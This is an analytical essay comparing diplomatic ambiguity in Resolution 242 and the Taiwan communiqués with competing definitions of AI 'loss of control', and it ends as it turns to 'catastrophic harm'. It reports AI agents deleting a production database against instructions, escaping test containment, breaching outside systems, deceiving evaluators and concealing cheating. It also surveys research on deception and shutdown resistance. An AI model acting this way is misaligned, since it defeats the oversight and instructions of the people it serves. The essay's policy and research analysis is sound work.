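# Constructive ambiguity in AI diplomacy: "loss of control", "catastrophic harm" and "human control"

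## What constructive ambiguity is

Constructive ambiguity is wording that negotiators leave open on purpose so that parties who disagree can accept the same text. Diplomats have used it for borders, arms sales and sovereignty. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because governments are publishing statements about "loss of control" (roughly, people no longer being able to direct, correct or stop an AI system), "catastrophic harm" and "human control", and rival governments may not mean the same things by these phrases. The statements that the United States and China issued in 2026 are a prominent example.

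Sometimes, though, negotiators leave wording open because nobody has a good definition yet, rather than as part of a bargain. Telling the two cases apart takes some care, and it is easier to learn on older texts because historians can now trace how they were drafted.

### The phrase and the practice

Writers usually credit the phrase to Henry Kissinger, US national security adviser and then secretary of state in the 1970s. He used it to describe his method in the talks between Egypt and Israel after their October 1973 war. The Nixon Foundation's *James Sebenius is co-author of “Kissinger the Negotiator”*, which summarises an interview with Sebenius, a Harvard scholar of negotiation, also attributes the term to Kissinger. Sebenius defines it as drafting that lets people proceed in ways they want but cannot openly state, often because of domestic politics. Journalists were using the term by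 1978, when Time's *The Uses and Abuses of Ambiguity* applied it to the Camp David accords between Egypt and Israel, which each signatory could welcome while interpreting the words differently.

Kissinger named the practice but did not invent it. François de Callières, who wrote an influential eighteenth-century treatise on negotiation, had already complained about obscure treaty articles and the quarrels they cause. Pehar's *Diplomatic Ambiguity* (2005) quotes him and defines an expression as ambiguous when it can carry several incompatible meanings and the context does not show which one applies. Pehar's example is "The spy put out the torch", which can mean that the spy displayed the torch or extinguished it. The reader cannot tell which is meant, but knows exactly what the possible meanings are.

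### Five ways to leave a text open

People use "ambiguous" for at least five different ways of leaving wording open. Three of the examples here come from US-China diplomacy over Taiwan. Kan (2013) collected the main texts of that diplomacy for the US Congress in *China/Taiwan*.

- Two distinct readings. In November 1973 Egypt and Israel agreed to hold talks "to settle the question of the return to the October 22 positions"; Egypt read a duty to return, Israel a duty to talk.
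- A vague boundary. In a 1982 communiqué the United States stated that it "intends to reduce gradually" its arms sales to Taiwan, with no rate and no end date.
- Generality. The UN Security Council's resolution of 1967 on the Middle East called for an end to "all claims or states of belligerency", which covers every such claim by any state in the region.
- Silence. The communiqué that established US-China relations in 1979 left out American arms sales to Taiwan, because the negotiators had not settled the matter.
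- Parallel texts. In December 1978 Washington published a statement that it "expects" a peaceful settlement over Taiwan, while Beijing published its own, calling the manner of reunification "entirely China's internal affair".

Generality differs from the other four forms in this list because a general term may be clear about each case it covers. It counts as constructive ambiguity only when negotiators choose it to avoid listing cases they would fight over. The other four leave questions undecided in different ways. When a text has two readings, the parties dispute which meaning is right, whereas with a vague boundary they accept the meaning but argue about where the line falls. Silence leaves no wording to interpret, and parallel texts leave no common wording. A single document can combine several of these forms.

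### Resolution 242: the missing "the"

In June 1967 Israel captured Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights in a six-day war with its Arab neighbours. On 22 November the UN Security Council voted on a British draft, which became *Resolution 242 (1967)*. Its operative clause reads "Withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict", with neither "the" nor "all" before "territories".

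The surrounding text supports both readings. The preamble stresses that acquiring territory by war is inadmissible, which suggests that Israel must leave everything it took. But the next clause gives every state in the area a right to "secure and recognized boundaries", which can be taken to mean that the old armistice lines were neither secure nor recognised, and that the parties may draw new ones. The French version, which is equally official, says "des territoires occupés", most naturally "from the occupied territories". An American participant later wrote that he and his colleagues had found no way to express the English meaning in French.

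Everyone in the chamber knew about the problem. In the UN Security Council's verbatim record, *Mideast situation* (1967), India's representative said before the vote that he understood the draft to require withdrawal from all the territories, which he listed as Sinai, Gaza, the Old City of Jerusalem, the Jordanian land west of the river and the Syrian land. He did allow for mutual adjustments of the border. Lord Caradon, the British sponsor, did not contradict him. He replied that only the resolution would bind its supporters, and that "All of us, no doubt, have our own views and interpretations and understandings". The Council then adopted the draft unanimously.

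After the vote, Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, told the Indian representative not to read "adjectives and place-names" into the text. He said the negotiators had discussed those details at length and deliberately left them out to avoid prejudicing anyone's bargaining position. The Soviet delegate said his country had voted for the draft as India interpreted it. The French delegate relied on the French text, which he considered unambiguous.

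The open clause secured a unanimous vote and a UN envoy whom the main parties were prepared to receive. Nigeria, India and Mali had sponsored a draft with a clearer withdrawal clause. Nigeria's delegate still thought that draft balanced, but said the parties were not ready to cooperate with an envoy appointed under it. If he was right, the choice in November 1967 was between an open text and no text. Syria, which was not a member of the Council, would have preferred no text. Its representative objected that the open text included no time limit for withdrawal and no means of ensuring it.

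The envoy, Gunnar Jarring, never obtained a settlement. Egypt and Israel made peace in 1979, in a treaty that referred to Resolution 242 and, as the online encyclopedia Palquest notes, provided for withdrawal to the international border between Egypt and Mandate Palestine. Because the treaty named a line, the two governments did not need to decide what "territories" had meant in 1967. On the other fronts the argument continued. Forty years after the vote, Lynk's *Conceived in Law* still described three competing readings: complete withdrawal, minor changes to the border, and permission for Israel to keep some of the land. The resolution's wording started a process but did not settle the central question. Political scientists have studied whether loose treaties generally help later cooperation, using many more cases than this one.

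### Taiwan: "acknowledges" and its two translations

In 1972 the United States still recognised the government in Taipei as the government of China, but President Nixon wanted a working relationship with the government in Beijing, which claimed Taiwan as a province. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 27 February, each side had its own paragraph on Taiwan. In the American paragraph, the United States "acknowledges" that "all Chinese" on the two sides of the Taiwan Strait believe there is one China that includes Taiwan, and does not challenge that position. Taken literally, this describes what other people believe.

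The drafters chose those words with care. In a memoir that Kan cites, the White House aide John Holdridge wrote that an earlier version had "all people" where the final one has "all Chinese". The State Department objected that some people on the island considered themselves Taiwanese and did not think the island belonged to China. Holdridge thought the formula would offend neither Beijing nor Taipei, since both held that Taiwan was Chinese. The Chinese text rendered "acknowledges" as *renshi*, a mild verb close to "be aware of".

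In private, Nixon had already gone further. Five days before the communiqué, he told Premier Zhou Enlai that there was one China, that Taiwan was part of it, and that, if he could control his bureaucracy, American officials would stop calling the island's status undetermined. This fits Sebenius's definition closely. The two leaders disagreed less than the published text suggests, and its wording was partly meant to manage opinion in the United States.

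The communiqué of 1 January 1979, which established diplomatic relations, kept the English verb "acknowledges" but applied it to "the Chinese position" on Taiwan, where the earlier text had referred to the views of Chinese people on both sides of the strait. The Chinese text changed more, replacing *renshi* with *chengren* ("recognise"), a verb that suggests acceptance. American officials could therefore tell Congress that they had endorsed nothing, while Chinese officials could point to a document in which the United States appeared to agree with them.

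In February 1979, while the Senate was debating future relations with Taiwan, Senator Jacob Javits raised the discrepancy. Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher answered that "we regard the English text as being the binding text". Washington did not get the Chinese word changed, and the two governments used *chengren* again in their 1982 communiqué.

The United States and China have maintained relations even though they still disagree. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in April 1979, which provides for defensive arms for the island. Beijing maintains that the two countries established relations on the basis of its "One China principle". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Beijing’s “One China Principle” and the U.S. “One China Policy”* (2026) calls that claim false and the 1979 rendering a "deliberate mistranslation". The commission reports to the US Congress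 and is hardly neutral, but there is better evidence. Jessica Drun, writing for CCP Watch (2017), compared China's communiqués with five other countries and found the same switch from "acknowledge" to *chengren* in three of them, which makes an accidental error unlikely.

### Who knows that the readings differ

Besides intent, open texts differ in what each side knows about the other's reading. There are three possibilities.

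Both sides may know that they interpret a text differently. In the Security Council in 1967, delegates read their interpretations into the record within minutes of the vote. At Camp David, letters accompanying the accords spelled out some of the diverging views, as Time reported. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004) analyses Resolution 1441 on Iraq as a case of intentional ambiguity. The Council passed the resolution unanimously in November 2002, but by the following March its members were openly split over whether it permitted an invasion.

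Sometimes only one side knows that the text is ambiguous. Callières described a treaty between an ignorant party and a skilful one, who keeps the obscure article in reserve as a pretext for war. According to Pehar, the political scientist Fred Iklé made a similar argument about the Yalta agreement of 1945, that the Soviet government knew what Washington expected for Poland and later pretended to have understood something else. Yalta may be a poor example, however, because Averell Harriman, then the American ambassador in Moscow, recalled that President Roosevelt knew about the ambiguities and accepted them as long as he could interpret them his own way.

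Sometimes neither side knows that the wording is ambiguous. The classic example is the English contract case *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), in which a buyer and a seller agreed on cotton arriving from Bombay on the ship *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed months apart, and the men didn't realize until the cotton arrived that each had a different one in mind.

An ambiguous text is an agreement to disagree only if both sides know it is ambiguous. A government that signs knowing the other's reading accepts the risk that the other will act on it, and cannot later claim it was tricked. If only one side knows, the other has consented to what it believes the text means, and the informed side holds an option the other never granted. If neither knows, they have a misunderstanding that will last until an event exposes it. An essay in the magazine YaleGlobal argues that ambiguity does good only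 when the parties consent to it. That seems right as far as it goes, but knowing consent makes a bargain honest without making it last. One of the essay's examples is the Minsk agreement on eastern Ukraine, which did not prevent Russia's full invasion in 2022.

What the parties know can also change, and outsiders may be unable to reconstruct it. Accounts of the 1979 communiqué differ. The UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation's *The One-China Policy* reports that Chinese negotiators insisted on *chengren*, which suggests that the Americans noticed the word and did not object. Clark's *China-US recognition*, a post on a personal website, reports that the American side later said it had missed the nuance. The institute is the more authoritative source, but neither account settles what the negotiators understood during the negotiations. The difference was certainly public by February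 1979, and both governments knew of it when the same verb reappeared in 1982.

### Deliberate openness or an immature concept

A phrase can be ambiguous because negotiators deliberately kept it that way, or because nobody can yet define it precisely. The published wording may look identical in both cases, but three kinds of evidence help distinguish them.

Drafting history, where it exists, is the most direct evidence of whether an ambiguity was deliberate. For Resolution 242, the evidence includes Eban's statement on the day of its adoption and that of the British foreign secretary, Michael Stewart, who told Parliament in December 1969 that the omission of "all" was deliberate. If a term were vague because the concept was immature, the drafting history would show negotiators borrowing a phrase from experts or an earlier statement and keeping it from draft to draft without anyone contesting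 it.

A rejected definition is the strongest evidence that ambiguity is deliberate, because it shows that negotiators had a more precise wording and declined it. In 1967, for example, the delegates had a Latin American draft from July that called for withdrawal from "all the territories", and Argentina's representative told the Council that he would have preferred it. If no draft ever contained a sharper definition, it is harder to tell whether the ambiguity was deliberate. Perhaps no such definition existed, or perhaps everyone thought it unwise to propose one.

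What each government says at home also helps show whether an ambiguity is deliberate. Beijing holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the People's Republic is its sole legal government. American policy takes no position on who has sovereignty over Taiwan. When two governments hold precise and incompatible positions at home but share an open phrase in a common text, that is about as clear a sign of design as one can expect. If neither government could tell its own officials what the term covers, the concept probably isn't ready. If only one has a working definition, the other should worry, because this is how one-sided knowledge arises.

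These tests have limits. Archives open slowly, and the record of Nixon's talks with Zhou became public only in December 2003, almost 32 years after the event. An outsider studying a recent summit therefore mostly has to rely on the positions each government publishes at home, and must check their dates, since a government can sharpen a position after signing. Beijing's 1993 white paper on Taiwan mentioned the "principle of one China" four times in passing, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, and its 2000 successor used the term 41 times, although China's own paragraph in the 1972 communiqué already contained the substance of the principle. The two explanations can also both be true, because negotiators may be happy that a concept is immature and do nothing to develop it faster.

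### How treaty law settles meaning

International law has rules for interpreting ambiguous treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted by a UN conference in 1969, sets them out in three articles.

Under Article 31, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and any related agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter must also consider later agreements between the parties and later practice that shows a common understanding. A term carries a special meaning only if the parties intended it to, so one government's internal definition is not enough by itself.

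Under Article 32, an interpreter may use the preparatory work and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty to confirm a meaning. The interpreter may also use them to find a meaning if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurd result.

Article 33 covers treaties authenticated in more than one language. Each version has equal authority unless the parties have agreed that one prevails, and the terms are presumed to have the same meaning in all of them. If a difference remains after applying the other rules, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the versions, having regard to the treaty's object and purpose. In a thesis on multilingual treaties, Tarasova asks what happens if the difference conceals an agreement not to agree. The presumption then requires a judge to find a single meaning even though the negotiators deliberately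 did not settle on one.

The method leaves room for opposing readings of Resolution 242. The resolution is not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice held in 2010 that the Vienna rules may give guidance on interpreting Security Council resolutions, alongside other factors. An advocate of full withdrawal would argue from Article 33 that full withdrawal reconciles the English and French texts, because the English plural, written without "the", can include all the territories, while the French can hardly mean only some. An opponent would cite Article 32 and the drafters' refusal to write "all". Both arguments are reasonable, so ending the dispute requires someone with the authority to choose between them. An international court has that authority only when the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction.

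AI diplomacy usually produces political declarations, which are joint statements designed to create no legal obligation. The Vienna Convention's method of interpretation does not apply to them, because the Convention covers only written agreements governed by international law. An earlier example is the 1982 communiqué on arms sales to Taiwan. Kan records that lawyers from the State and Justice Departments told a Senate subcommittee that it was not an international agreement and "imposes no obligations on either party under international law". In American law, it was a statement of what the president intended to do.

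Each government was then free to attach its own conditions. Three weeks before the communiqué, President Reagan had sent word to Taiwan's president that the American commitments would lapse if Beijing gave up its peaceful policy towards the island. The published text has only an introductory phrase on this point, "Having in mind the foregoing statements of both sides". No tribunal is responsible for deciding whether that phrase makes the promise to reduce arms sales conditional.

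## What "loss of control" means to those who use it

"Loss of control" is a much newer term in diplomacy than "territories" or "acknowledges", and the experts who use it have not settled on a meaning. Published definitions mostly agree on the rough idea but disagree about who has to lose control, for how long, and to what kind of system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even writers who discuss the subject at length often fail to define control.

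### Two glossaries from one dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Track 2 participants are experts from rival states who have no authority to commit their governments. The two teams decided to each write a glossary, so that each side could see what the other meant by a term without having to accept that meaning. Unlike constructive ambiguity, the glossaries expose differences, which is easier to do when the participants are not signing an agreement.

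Brookings (2024) first published the American glossary in August 2024. The American team added nine terms in March 2025 and one more on 20 January 2026. Its members borrow from government publications where they can, but none of the entries is official.

The glossary's entry describes loss of control as a context in which humans are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The possible causes it lists are misalignment (the system pursues aims that people did not intend) and a capability for deception, self-improvement and self-replication. The entry sets no minimum level of harm, and the glossary's casualty thresholds appear only in a separate entry on catastrophic risk. Another entry covers an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which can arise even when a government uses a weapon intentionally and the weapon works.

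The Chinese counterpart is Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) by Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. Tsinghua CISS posted the paper on the same day in January 2026 that Brookings added its single new term, so the two teams probably coordinated their entries on loss of control.

Li reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of "loss of control" as applied to AI. He therefore starts with the ordinary Chinese word, *shikong*, which is the opposite of control, so defining control also defines its loss. He finds two dimensions in the word: a thing can stop working according to set rules or human wishes, or people can lose the ability to operate and manage it.

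His proposed definition joins both dimensions with "or". An AI system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people cannot exercise "effective oversight and intervention" over it. Only the second half resembles the American entry. Taken literally, the first half covers any system that malfunctions, even one that an engineer can switch off immediately.

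Li also lists two special kinds of loss of control. In "behavioral loss of control", an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) leaves its intended course, with unpredictable physical consequences. The second is loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. AI models absorb some of this knowledge in training, and terrorists could use a model to acquire it and build weapons. In this scenario the authorities have lost control of dangerous knowledge, but the AI system is still under somebody's control and may be doing exactly what its user asks.

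Li's paper ends by suggesting that two tests from international law could apply to AI by analogy. Courts use these tests to decide when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group. Under the "overall control" test, a state controls a group if it helps organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as financing, training or equipping it. The stricter "effective control" test requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. In Li's analogy, "the AI system" replaces the armed group.

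The two tests would often give opposite results. A company that trains an agent, equips it and sets its task has something like overall control of it. If the agent then breaks into another company's computers without being ordered to, the company did not have effective control of that act. The analogy is also imperfect, because courts use these tests to decide who is responsible after the event, and a state can be responsible for a militia that it is unable to restrain. But people who worry about loss of control mostly want to know whether anyone can still stop the system.

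### The safety report, the EU code and the Senate bill

The strictest of the well-known definitions comes from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its 2025 edition describes scenarios in which AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control", with "no clear path to ...". The 2026 edition keeps the central idea, which Chin and colleagues summarise as AI systems operating outside human control. According to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal review that miclchen wrote with an AI model, the 2026 edition also assessed current systems as lacking the capabilities for such scenarios but improving in relevant areas.

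The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, sets a lower bar because it does not require the loss of control to be permanent. It covers cases in which people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The rest of the passage, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), lists possible sources of the loss, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal changes.

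The choice of definition affects which incidents count as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told not to change anything. This arguably meets the EU definition, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not the International AI Safety Report's, because people easily regained control.

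A third definition comes from the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that the US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in 2025. Under the bill, a system is out of control if it behaves contrary to its instructions, deviates from its designers' or operators' rules, changes its safety constraints without authorisation, operates beyond its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, or subverts oversight or shutdown. A seventh, catch-all condition covers systems that behave unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

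It is unclear whether those last words limit the whole list or only the seventh item. If they limit only the seventh, a chatbot that ignores a request to answer in one paragraph is out of control under the bill, because it has behaved contrary to its instructions and meeting any one of the seven items is enough. The senators are very unlikely to have wanted that result.

### Several Chinese senses of "control"

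Li took the passage on weapons knowledge from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. According to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, guided the work. The standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released the framework in September 2025, with contributions from leading laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The framework is not binding, but its predecessor led to technical standards within months.

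Framework 2.0 also describes something much closer to the American idea. It warns that AI might one day make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. An appendix calls for humans to keep the final decision, and the countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

The official English uses "loss of control" or "loss of human control" for both the runaway AI and the terrorists with weapons knowledge. The Chinese that Li quotes does not consistently distinguish them either. The entry on runaway AI uses "breaking away from human control" (*tuoli renlei kongzhi*) and the entry on weapons knowledge uses *shikong*. But the framework's principle on preventing loss of control also uses *shikong* for risks that threaten human survival, and calls for AI to stay under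 human control. Readers of either version have to infer from context which danger is meant.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, shifts the emphasis to agents. Its principle on preventing loss of control now singles out agents whose behaviour goes out of control. Elsewhere the framework uses *shikong* in the ordinary engineering sense, for a single robot going wrong in a warehouse or on a production line. It still lists breaking away from human control separately, among the risks that AI poses to society as a whole. The preface adds a new concern that AI has begun to show self-accelerating improvement, whose speed and direction might exceed what humans can predict and control. Like its predecessor, the new version is guidance. A legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) called it a yardstick that regulators can hold up to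 companies.

Chinese officials have used a related word, *kekong* ("controllable"), for much longer. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the World AI Conference of July 2026, the China analyst Rebecca Arcesati notes that this may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A "controllable" chip could be one that no foreign government can cut off. At the conference, President Xi Jinping spoke of preventing loss of control (*shikong*). Arcesati identifies this as his first known use of the term for risks specific to AI. She thinks it probably refers to AI systems going wrong, but doubts that it shows concern about misalignment as safety researchers abroad understand it. An essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before Xi spoke, suggested a wider notion of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power in an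 age of AI.

Political control has had the most legal force so far. According to the Jamestown Foundation, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to "adhere to core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion of state power. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI regulations. *The party’s AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and discusses Chinese AI safety under the heading of political control. That label fits the 2023 rules better than it fits the frameworks, which address shutdown, deception and self-replication, topics that have little to do with censorship.

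### Where the definitions differ

Definitions of loss of control differ on who loses it. In the International AI Safety Report, it has to be everyone. In the Senate bill, it is designers and operators, and Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, consider only developers. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that it is always relative to someone and to some level of goals, so one group can have control while another has lost it. On this view, people can lose control even if no AI system gains it, because disruption alone may put their goals out of reach. It seems to me that control is relative in ordinary language too, which makes "humans" an unhelpful word in a definition. For example, after a company publishes a model's weights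 (the numbers that make up the model), it can no longer switch off other people's copies, but each of those people can switch off their own.

Definitions also differ on whether loss of control can be reversible. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, require that there be no clear path to regaining control, but the EU code does not. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which deals with AI agents working inside the companies that build them, instead defines control as lost if people cannot constrain, audit, reverse or halt an agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This definition is attractive in practice because a shutdown that comes too late to prevent the harm is of little use.

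Writers also disagree about how capable the system must be. Stix and colleagues found some who reserve the term for AI that surpasses human intelligence, while Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Chin and colleagues set the lowest threshold, holding that AI far below superintelligence can already cause people to lose control to some degree.

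Those who use the term also differ on how quickly control would be lost. The scenario in Framework 2.0 is a sudden leap, while others fear that people will hand over decisions gradually until they can no longer take them back. The International AI Safety Report distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight because they trust the system or because competitors have delegated too.

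The last difference, between control and oversight, causes real trouble because people can have one without the other. A night watchman may see everything and be unable to intervene, while someone with a hand on the power switch may not know what the machine is doing. The American glossary's phrase "unable to direct or oversee" is strictly ambiguous. It can mean that people can do neither, or that they lack at least one of the two abilities. The EU code's "direct, modify, or shut down" has the same problem, and Stix and colleagues assume that losing any one of the three abilities is enough to count as loss of control.

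The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". By this they mean that the supporting evidence has serious flaws, not that the risk is unlikely. They considered only the kind of loss of control in which a system seeks power without its developers intending it, and only models released up to mid-2025. They did not consider gradual delegation. Under the Senate bill's definition, no such review would be needed to show that loss of control happens, because ordinary software agents meet that definition every day.

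### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues concluded that no single definition was adequate and proposed three degrees instead. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction.

To find these degrees, they searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for passages that explain in detail how an AI system could cause some outcome. They kept the passages that fit the definition in the EU code, the Senate bill, the International AI Safety Report or the Singapore Consensus. That left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in failures of critical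 infrastructure. The other four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

They wanted to rank the scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Since the scenarios rarely give such details, they used economic damage to stand for both, on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

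Damage of one dollar scores 0, and damage of 550 trillion dollars, an illustrative figure for an existential catastrophe, scores 100. The line between a deviation and bounded loss of control is at 1.4 billion dollars, which scores 62. That threshold is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 US government risk assessment, in which a cyberattack on data became a national-level event at one billion dollars.

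The scale is less informative than its two axes suggest. Each scenario has the same damage estimate on both axes, so severity and persistence cannot vary independently, as they do in real life. A brief power cut across a continent, for example, is severe but easy to end. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs about 30 billion dollars, a score of 71, so none of them is a "deviation". That category comes from the government's threshold, not from the scenarios. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are not exact.

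My more basic reservation is that the degrees measure damage, not control. Going by the number, a model that nobody can switch off would count as a deviation if it had so far done a million dollars' worth of harm. Still, the three words are useful in conversation. When an official warns of loss of control, it helps to ask which degree they mean, since it could be anything from a deleted database to the end of humanity.

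### Four test cases

Applying the definitions to particular events shows their differences more clearly than comparing their wording. In the first case, a model that a company is testing internally escapes containment and attacks outside computers before staff stop it. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents involving such escapes and attacks, and a UN scientific panel reviewed OpenAI's in its first thematic brief that September. According to the summary of the brief in *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), an article by the Chinese local broadcaster 青州广电, an agent in a cybersecurity exercise got around its restrictions, entered another company's systems, deceived evaluators and tried to cover up its cheating.

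In the second case, terrorists download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can obtain, and it gives them the help they ask for. In the third, companies and governments delegate more and more decisions to AI, each for sensible reasons. In the fourth, a chatbot in a country with strict censorship produces political content that the state forbids and the provider tried to block.

The answers in the table follow from the published wording. The people who wrote the definitions might not accept all of them.

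| Definition | Escape from containment | Terrorists with an open-weight model | Gradual delegation | Output that escapes censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American glossary (Brookings) | Yes, while it lasts | No | Only once people cannot take decisions back | No |
| Chinese glossary paper (Tsinghua CISS) | Yes | Yes, explicitly | Yes, once oversight is ineffective | Arguably |
| International AI Safety Report | No, since staff can stop it | No | Yes, if there is no clear way back | No |
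| EU code of practice | Yes | Probably not | Doubtful | Only on a very broad reading |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | Unclear | Probably not | Yes, taken literally |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Partly | Yes, explicitly | Not as a sudden escape, though human final say is a principle | Mainly a content risk |

Most people would call the first case loss of control, but the most widely endorsed scientific definition, in the International AI Safety Report, is reserved for something worse and excludes the case if staff can stop the model. The case fits Framework 2.0 only in part, because the runaway AI described there acquires outside resources but also becomes self-aware and competes for power. TC260 addressed the gap in version 3.0, which describes models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. It classes this as unexpected model behaviour and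 says that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI. Version 3.0 keeps a separate category for AI breaking away from human control, so even the new framework seems to treat escape from a test environment as less serious than that.

Whether the terrorist case counts as loss of control depends on whose control is meant. Somebody controls the model, so it is not outside "anyone's control". The Senate bill refers to the intentions of "designers or operators", and in this case the two want opposite things. The Chinese texts explicitly include the case because they address the authorities' control over weapons knowledge.

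Gradual delegation is hard to capture with any definition based on misbehaviour, because every system may do what people ask and shut down on request. People lose control when a shutdown would do too much harm for anyone to request it. Stix and colleagues set human disempowerment aside as too uncertain for their method, so Apollo's degrees of loss of control do not help much here either.

The US Senate bill's definition of loss of control covers a failure of Chinese censorship. Under the bill, a system is out of control if it deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set, and a Chinese provider's ban on discussing a political subject is such a rule. The Chinese texts are less direct. Li's paper includes, among its measures for loss of control, guardrails that ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety" of generated content. A regulator could use that phrase to treat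 forbidden speech as a control problem, but neither the paper nor the passages it quotes from Framework 2.0 equates forbidden speech with loss of control.

### National lines, or lines within each country

Some of these differences do follow national lines. Among the six definitions, only the two Chinese ones explicitly include terrorists who obtain weapons knowledge, and it is Chinese policy that links controllable AI to political content. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS argues that because nobody can prove which AI risk is the greatest, each power chooses the vocabulary that suits its strategy. American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models", for example, presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the danger and the indispensable partners in controlling it.

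But not all Chinese experts follow the framework. In an interview published by the newsletter Pekingnology, Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, distinguished malicious use from the risk of losing control, which he considered the most worrying. He had made the same distinction two years earlier as a co-author of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which lists malicious uses alongside "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". The computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers signed that article with Western colleagues. Chinese interest in the problem also predates the recent diplomacy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Gao Wen, the director of a major Chinese laboratory, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to control them.

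China's Framework 2.0 refers to losing control of weapons knowledge, a usage that an American nuclear inspector would easily understand. Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" can refer to missing radioactive material in the nuclear sector, and to an adversary gaining control of a weapon in defence.

Observers disagree about how seriously Chinese officials take the runaway-AI sense. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found regulators still focused on information security and content, and predicted that proposals about loss-of-control scenarios would gain little traction. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements that suggest greater concern, including a 2023 remark by China's UN ambassador that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". But MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence,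 was looking for encouraging quotations, and public speeches commit a government to little. Framework 3.0 is better evidence, because domestic regulators will use it and it describes specific failures of shutdown and containment. It appeared in September, after Asia Society's visit. I still would not infer that Beijing ranks these risks above political content, since the binding rules so far suggest the opposite.

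The American side is at least as divided. The glossary defines loss of control by whether people can direct or oversee a system, while the Senate bill includes almost any disobedience. The bill is closer to the first half of Li's definition than to the American glossary. An American researcher who follows the International AI Safety Report would reject both the bill and that half of Li's definition as too broad.

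"Loss of control" looks mainly like an immature concept by the tests that helped with Resolution 242. Washington and Beijing each had a precise position on Taiwan at home, but Li finds no established definition of "loss of control" in Chinese, and Stix and colleagues find no consensus in the mostly Western literature they reviewed. The exception is weapons knowledge, where Chinese officials have a published reading that an American counterpart might not expect. That reading is available in English, so an American negotiator could reasonably be expected to know it.

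## What counts as catastrophic harm

Most people who use the phrase "catastrophic harm" agree that it means harm on a very large scale, but differ over how large. The phrase entered AI diplomacy at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. Its key sentence concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

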